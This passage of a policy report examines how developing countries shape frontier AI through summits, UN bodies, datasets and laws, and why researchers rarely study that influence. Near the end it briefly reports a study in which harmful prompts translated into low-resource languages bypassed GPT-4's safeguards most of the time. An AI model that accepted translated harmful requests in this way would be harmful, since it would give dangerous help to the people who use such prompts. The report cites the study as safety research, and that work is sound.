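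The critics have the better case on severe risks, which neither the declaration nor the company pledges mention. The word count alone proves little, since the declaration discusses "secure and trusted" AI instead. The declaration drew many signatories partly because it asked little of them. It is not binding, and at the same summit the White House official Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that the American signature may mean Washington will accept voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal institutions.

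Rich countries began the shift away from safety, and India took it further and gave it a new purpose, development. References to safety had already fallen by more than half at the Paris summit. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days later, and in June 2025 the United States removed "safety" from its own institute's name.

India also had less control over the text than over the agenda. One of the summit's working groups proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of testing tools, but negotiators renamed it the "Trusted AI Commons". DGA Group reports that "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, is missing from the final declaration, and suggests that outside pressure softened parts of it. The EU endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support from some projects it thought duplicated the UN's work.

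Companies have since made safety pledges elsewhere. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a White House plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Four of the six had also signed in New Delhi. In December several leading developers signed ten principles for responsible AI, which the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, had drafted after a meeting hosted by King Charles III (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). These agreements are also voluntary. But the pledge on audits and controls came out of talks between an American president and mostly American companies, while the New Delhi summit, which many developing countries joined, dealt with other matters.

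Developing countries may also find it harder to set the next agendas, because high-income countries will host the next two summits, Switzerland in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates after that. Singh and colleagues think the focus on development will be hard to reverse and suggest that Switzerland start talks on an international institution that could audit AI models independently. Such an institution could give evaluators in poorer countries the access to models that companies now restrict.

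### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Developing countries have more formal power in the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote. In September 2024 the members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which called for a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Zambia and Sweden led the negotiations on the compact. Spain and Costa Rica then led the talks on the details of the panel and the dialogue, and the Assembly created both in August 2025.

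The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. No more than two can have the same nationality, so the United States and China can together hold at most four seats, despite having most of the world's AI computing power. One of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

That vote shows that a majority can act without American consent, although many rich countries also voted in favour. Developing countries' responsibility for the panel itself is harder to judge, because the UN secretary-general and European governments also wanted one, and countries that lead a negotiation don't necessarily decide its result.

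The panel's task is to assess evidence without recommending policies. One of its findings is the mistranslation of "antibiotics" as "insecticides" that Orembo cites. A mistake like that could be fatal in a rural clinic with nobody to check the translation, and a test in English would not reveal it. If the panel keeps reporting such failures, governments will find it harder to treat them as a local problem, but developers would still have to decide to fix them.

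The Assembly scheduled the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for July 2026 in Geneva and the next for New York in 2027. The Dialogue is meant to let governments discuss AI and share what works, and it can't impose a rule on a member state or a company. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (March 2026) therefore overstated the Dialogue's role in arguing that it would determine whether the principles from New Delhi became enforceable global standards.

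Money may matter more to the poorest countries than either body does. At the New Delhi summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund for AI, less than 3% of the $110 billion that one Indian company, Reliance, pledged to invest in AI and data infrastructure over seven years.

### China's alternative

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese technology and experience, especially with the Global South. China had already sponsored a UN resolution in 2024 on helping developing countries build their AI capacity, and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it.

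China's offer is attractive partly because, as DGA Group notes, Chinese laboratories dominate open-source AI, which many developing countries favour for its lower cost and adaptability. In New Delhi, Kratsios instead urged countries to build on American technology, and the US government announced a $200 million AI package for the Indo-Pacific region.

Whether the organisation would count as influence by developing countries depends on whether China is one, which is contested. If it is, then a developing country has proposed a global institution and can change what some leading developers do, because it regulates them. If it isn't, the organisation matters only if its other members can get something from China that it wouldn't otherwise have given. For example, they might ask Chinese developers to test every open model in members' languages before release.

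### Why one bloc is unlikely

Cai and Guan call the Global South "differentiated". The countries they include all have weak positions in the AI economy, but for different reasons, so they want different things. Malaysia has data centres to fill. India has start-ups that want to train larger models, and Kenya has data workers who want better pay. A country with none of these may mainly want cheap access to a model that works in its languages. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which Cai and Guan also include, can afford to buy chips in large numbers.

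An international limit on large training runs would divide these countries. It might drive tenants from Malaysia's data centres and one day stop Sarvam AI from building a larger model, while a small country with no data centres would lose nothing directly. A rule that companies must test their models in more languages would be much easier to agree on, since every government could support it without hurting its own industry. That may be why the New Delhi pledges include language testing.

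India's own diplomacy shows how hard it would be to hold a bloc together. On 20 February, the day after the company pledges, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to reduce dependence on Chinese supply chains for minerals, chips and AI. The other members that DGA Group lists are all high-income countries. India and the United States also pledged to favour regulation that puts growth before restriction, which would make it awkward for India to lead a campaign for strict limits on American developers. In November India signed another agreement with the United States and its partners, covering critical minerals, chip design and energy networks (Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026)).

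The Asia Group interprets India's position as hedging, because India has also made separate mineral deals with Argentina, Chile and Zambia. Hedging is sensible for a country that needs American chips and also wants to speak for the developing world. But the climate coalition held together because its members all demanded lighter duties than rich countries had. In AI, India can get chips and investment through its own deal with Washington, which would not benefit Zambia.

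## Why has the question been studied so little?

Researchers have written a great deal about what AI may do to poorer countries and how little say those countries have in governing it. Very few have tried to trace how those countries influence frontier models. The best-supported explanations are that a leading funder of AI governance research concentrates on the United States and China, and that no single field has the expertise to answer the question. Secrecy inside AI companies also makes the question harder to study.

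### What researchers have neglected

Work on developing regions' exclusion from AI governance is easy to find. Okolo and Raji alone cite several examples, including *Voice and Access in AI*, which argues that wider participation would spread AI's benefits and help manage its risks. Work on AI's effects on these regions is plentiful only compared with work on this report's question. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) calls the consequences of advanced AI for developing countries "comparatively underexplored".

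Hardly any literature addresses the reverse question of how developing countries could influence advanced AI. In 2023 Abungu and colleagues argued that some of them could, but didn't try to measure whether any had. Two years later their organisation, ILINA, still listed how Global South countries could exert influence among its open research questions. The main exception is the debate over DeepSeek's influence on other developers, which is relevant only if China counts as a developing country.

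Published counts cover research on related subjects. ETO's *AI safety*, a set of tables from a research-tracking project at Georgetown University, covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. Authors in the United States contributed to 21% of them, authors in China to 12% and authors in India to 4%. No African or Latin American country made the top ten. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) examined 692 papers on AI bias and found that 48.7% had first authors in the United States and 2.9% had first authors in India. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 relevant studies selected from about 1,500 records. It covered methods, risks, tests and how well safety training carries over between languages, but not whether any developer had adopted the results.

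These counts are a poor guide to the direction of influence because they record where authors work or what they write about. For example, a paper from Delhi on bias in Indian welfare systems would add to India's total, while a paper from Oxford that traced a Kenyan dataset into Google's Gemini would add to Britain's. None of the counts has a category for studies of how developing regions influence frontier models, so the scarcity of such studies has to be inferred from how rarely they turn up.

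### Did researchers assume these countries were bystanders?

Abungu and colleagues think the question is neglected because researchers assume developing countries have little influence on advanced AI. They call the assumption understandable, since these countries seem peripheral to building it. Iluobe and Selvan similarly suggest that people overlook Africa partly because it mostly consumes frontier AI. Both groups infer this from what researchers publish, and neither surveyed researchers about why they chose their subjects.

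As evidence, Abungu and colleagues cite a 2023 hiring round at Open Philanthropy, which they describe as by far the leading funder in the field. Open Philanthropy wanted AI governance staff who specialised in the United States, the EU, Britain or China. But it also listed international AI governance, which Abungu and colleagues leave out, and it described the list as incomplete. So it hadn't ruled out work on Kenya or India, though it named neither.

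The organisation is now called Coefficient Giving. Its 2026 job advertisement, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, sought specialists in American policy and a China specialist, but no longer named the EU or Britain. The AI governance team directed more than $140 million in 2025, compared with a 2023 target of more than $100 million a year. But job advertisements are weak evidence of where grants go, and the funder was also hiring generalists, who could support work anywhere.

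Its calls for proposals are more open. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, accepted applications from any country. But the funder typically preferred to start with grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year and favoured researchers at established institutions. African programmes can easily need less than that. Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, an appeal on a site where donors fund charitable projects, asked for stipends of $12,000 per fellow, so it would take 17 stipends to reach $200,000. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* describes a programme in Cape Town that costs about $20,500 per fellow. It had money for six fellows and room for up to nine more, and even all nine extra places would cost less than $200,000:

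9 × $20,500 = $184,500

Coefficient Giving would consider smaller requests that other funders had rejected, and it has a separate scheme for individuals' training.

Funding has also grown for the more familiar question of how AI will affect developing countries. Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* offered $10 million to $30 million in 2026 for work on AI's effects, with particular attention to the global poor. Its example projects include tracking jobs in outsourcing and helping governments whose revenue from labour taxes may shrink, but none is about how developing countries might influence AI.

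New research posts in Africa won't necessarily produce studies of Africa's influence on AI, because researchers there may reasonably choose to work on general problems. *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that the Cape Town fellows' topics included "similarity-based cooperative equilibria", a problem in game theory.

### Visas, language and access

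According to Manifund, the Cape Town fellowship aims partly to give international researchers an option when visa rules elsewhere are restrictive. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) mentions travel costs and language barriers only as possibilities, because most of its participants were from the Global North.

These obstacles would hold back every kind of research from poorer countries, so they can't explain why this question gets less attention than others. Despite them, Indian researchers contributed to 2,327 of the AI safety articles in ETO's tables. Governance researchers publish mostly outside the big technical conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found 26 policy and governance papers among roughly 2,300 safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences. A researcher who can't get a visa can still publish on governance,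 but she misses the chance to ask a company's engineers where they got an idea.

Some work may already exist but be hard to find because of language. In Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), a panel discussion, Maia Levy Daniel of the Trust and Safety Foundation said that "AI safety" has no perfect translation in Spanish. The usual word, *seguridad*, means both safety and security. A Mexican scholar might write about the same problem under the heading of human rights or data protection, and an English search for "AI safety" would miss it.

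Limited access to developers is a better explanation. Grace Chege of ILINA told the same panel that frontier companies usually decide alone which parts of a model to release, and sometimes who gets them. Without a company's help, it's very hard to find out whether a closed model was trained on a particular dataset. But this lack of access affects researchers in London almost as much as those in Nairobi, so it explains why few people anywhere have answered the question.

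### A question between fields

| Field | A typical question | Where researchers usually publish |
|---|---|---|
| Language technology | Does this method work in Hausa? | Computational linguistics conferences |
| Development studies | Who in Nigeria gains or loses from AI? | Social science journals |
| AI governance | Which rules would make frontier developers act safely? | Think-tank reports, law journals and preprints |

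Studying this question takes expertise from people who have few reasons to meet. If a Hausa dataset led a company to change its post-training, a language technologist would know whether the data was any good, a governance researcher might know whom to ask at the company, and a development economist would know how to test whether the dataset caused the change. But reviewers at a linguistics conference might consider interviews with company staff off-topic, and researchers at a Washington think tank may never hear of the dataset.

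The best evidence of such divisions comes from the split between AI safety and AI ethics research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. It associates AI safety with advanced systems and existential risk, and AI ethics more with present harms such as bias. About 83% of collaborations were within one of the two groups, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between them. The study left out preprints and didn't cover development studies, so how separate the three fields in the table are is still unmeasured.

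Safety researchers have also paid little attention to some of the people their work might affect, even as the field has grown. *Whose Safety?* (2026) finds that safety research's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% over six years, yet none of the 2,182 safety papers names Black or African-diaspora communities. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, 2026) notes that researchers have only recently begun to ask whether safety work adequately represents different languages.

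Researchers in developing regions may also care more about other questions. On the Brookings panel, Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies wanted AI safety in the Caribbean to include control over local data, economic resilience and the environment. Someone with those priorities would reasonably study how AI affects the Caribbean before studying the region's influence on AI.

### Why influence is hard to measure

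To show influence, a researcher has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Penda Health could give its AI tool to half its clinicians and compare the two groups. Nobody can limit Masakhane's published datasets to half the frontier developers, because all of them can download the data at the same time.

Citations and authorship are unreliable evidence of where an idea came from. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship partly because citations are a noisy sign of intellectual influence. An engineer may cite a paper she never used, or pick up an idea second-hand and cite only the paper where she found it. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact* adds that in international projects, the southern partner may supply data and access to communities while the northern partner controls publication and credit. Counting first authors would then credit the wrong country with the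 idea.

The choice of countries matters as well. Leaving out China, as ILINA does, cuts developing countries' share of the articles in ETO's tables from as much as 16% to India's 4% plus whatever came from countries below the top ten. A review could also wrongly generalize a result from India to a hundred countries. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this mistake by checking whether a pattern earlier research had found in pictures of Indians also held for 12 other countries.

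### Two studies that researchers could do now

Researchers could trace datasets into models by listing every language dataset that groups in, say, India, Kenya and Nigeria released in 2023, then checking whether anyone had used them. Starting with known successes would exaggerate the influence. If groups released 40 datasets and frontier developers used two, researchers who started with the developers would find those two but miss the other 38, so they wouldn't see that only 5% had been used.

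The researchers would then search model reports, documentation and public code for each dataset's name, and record whether the developer trained on it, tested with it or only cited it. They would also ask the developer what it would have used instead. They could also compare the languages that the datasets cover with similar languages that they don't. Suppose a company's next model improves by 12 points in the first group and 9 points in the second. The datasets might explain the extra 3 points, provided that both groups had been improving at the same rate before. The comparison would need a new test, since a model trained on a dataset may have memorised its questions.

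Some companies won't say whether they trained on a particular dataset. People who make new datasets can prepare for this by adding a few invented sentences that appear nowhere else. If a model can later complete those sentences, its developer almost certainly trained it on the dataset or a copy of it. The developer may still have used the data even if the model can't complete them. Even proof of training wouldn't show that the model needed the dataset.

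Another study could compare companies' conduct before and after a rule. Vietnam's AI law is a good candidate because the deadline for most existing systems hasn't passed, so researchers still have time to record what companies do now. Suppose ten companies offer image generators in both Vietnam and a neighbouring country without such a law. Before the deadline, four of them label AI-generated pictures in each country. Afterwards nine do so in Vietnam and six in the neighbouring country. The usual estimate of the law's effect is

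(9 − 4) − (6 − 4) = 3 companies.

This calculation could miss the most important effect, which is the law's influence abroad. If the two extra companies in the neighbouring country began labelling pictures because they had applied Vietnam's rule everywhere, the calculation subtracts that influence. A better design would compare companies within the neighbouring country that also operate in Vietnam with those that don't. The researchers would also have to allow for similar rules elsewhere, since India already makes platforms label AI-generated media.

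### Is the neglect reasonable?

There is a strong case for giving the question low priority. A few American and Chinese companies make most of the decisions about frontier models, and their own governments can regulate them directly. Clear cases of influence from other countries are rare. Coefficient Giving believes that transformative AI may arrive sooner than people had expected, which leaves less time to build up research in new places. It also says that a shortage of staff limits its work more than a shortage of money. Its grantmakers in this area each direct more than $10 million a year on average, so in the month one of them spent on a small programme in Nairobi, she could have directed over $800,000 elsewhere.

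This is a good reason not to move a large part of the budget, but a weak reason to leave the question almost unstudied. If the two studies above cost $100,000 together, that would be 0.07% of what the AI governance team directed in 2025. The funder could also save staff time by letting an organisation in the region choose the projects.

Influence may also be large at particular points even if it is small on average. Malaysia's data centres are one example. Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy gave the Brookings panel another example, the scam centres in countries such as Myanmar and Cambodia, which involve hundreds of thousands of people and cost Americans billions of dollars a year. He wants developers' cybersecurity tests to draw on regional experts who know how these criminals work. A tester in San Francisco could easily leave out the steps where a model would help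 the criminals most.

Research on local languages offers some support to both sides. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which harmful English prompts translated into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. Testing in neglected languages exposed a serious flaw in one of the best models of the time. But the researchers who ran the experiment worked at Brown University in the United States, so a sceptic could reply that developers can find such flaws without help from poorer countries.

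A sceptic might also treat the shortage of documented cases as evidence that influence is small. How good that evidence is depends on how many real cases outsiders would notice. Suppose there have been ten, and each had a 10% chance of leaving a public trace that somebody found. The chance that nobody found any of them is

0.9^10 ≈ 35%.

If each case had a 50% chance, the figure would be about 0.1%. Laws are probably closer to the higher rate because they are easier to trace than methods. If laws in lower-income countries often changed frontier products worldwide, somebody would probably have noticed. Training data and methods are probably closer to the lower rate, and hardly anyone has looked for their influence.
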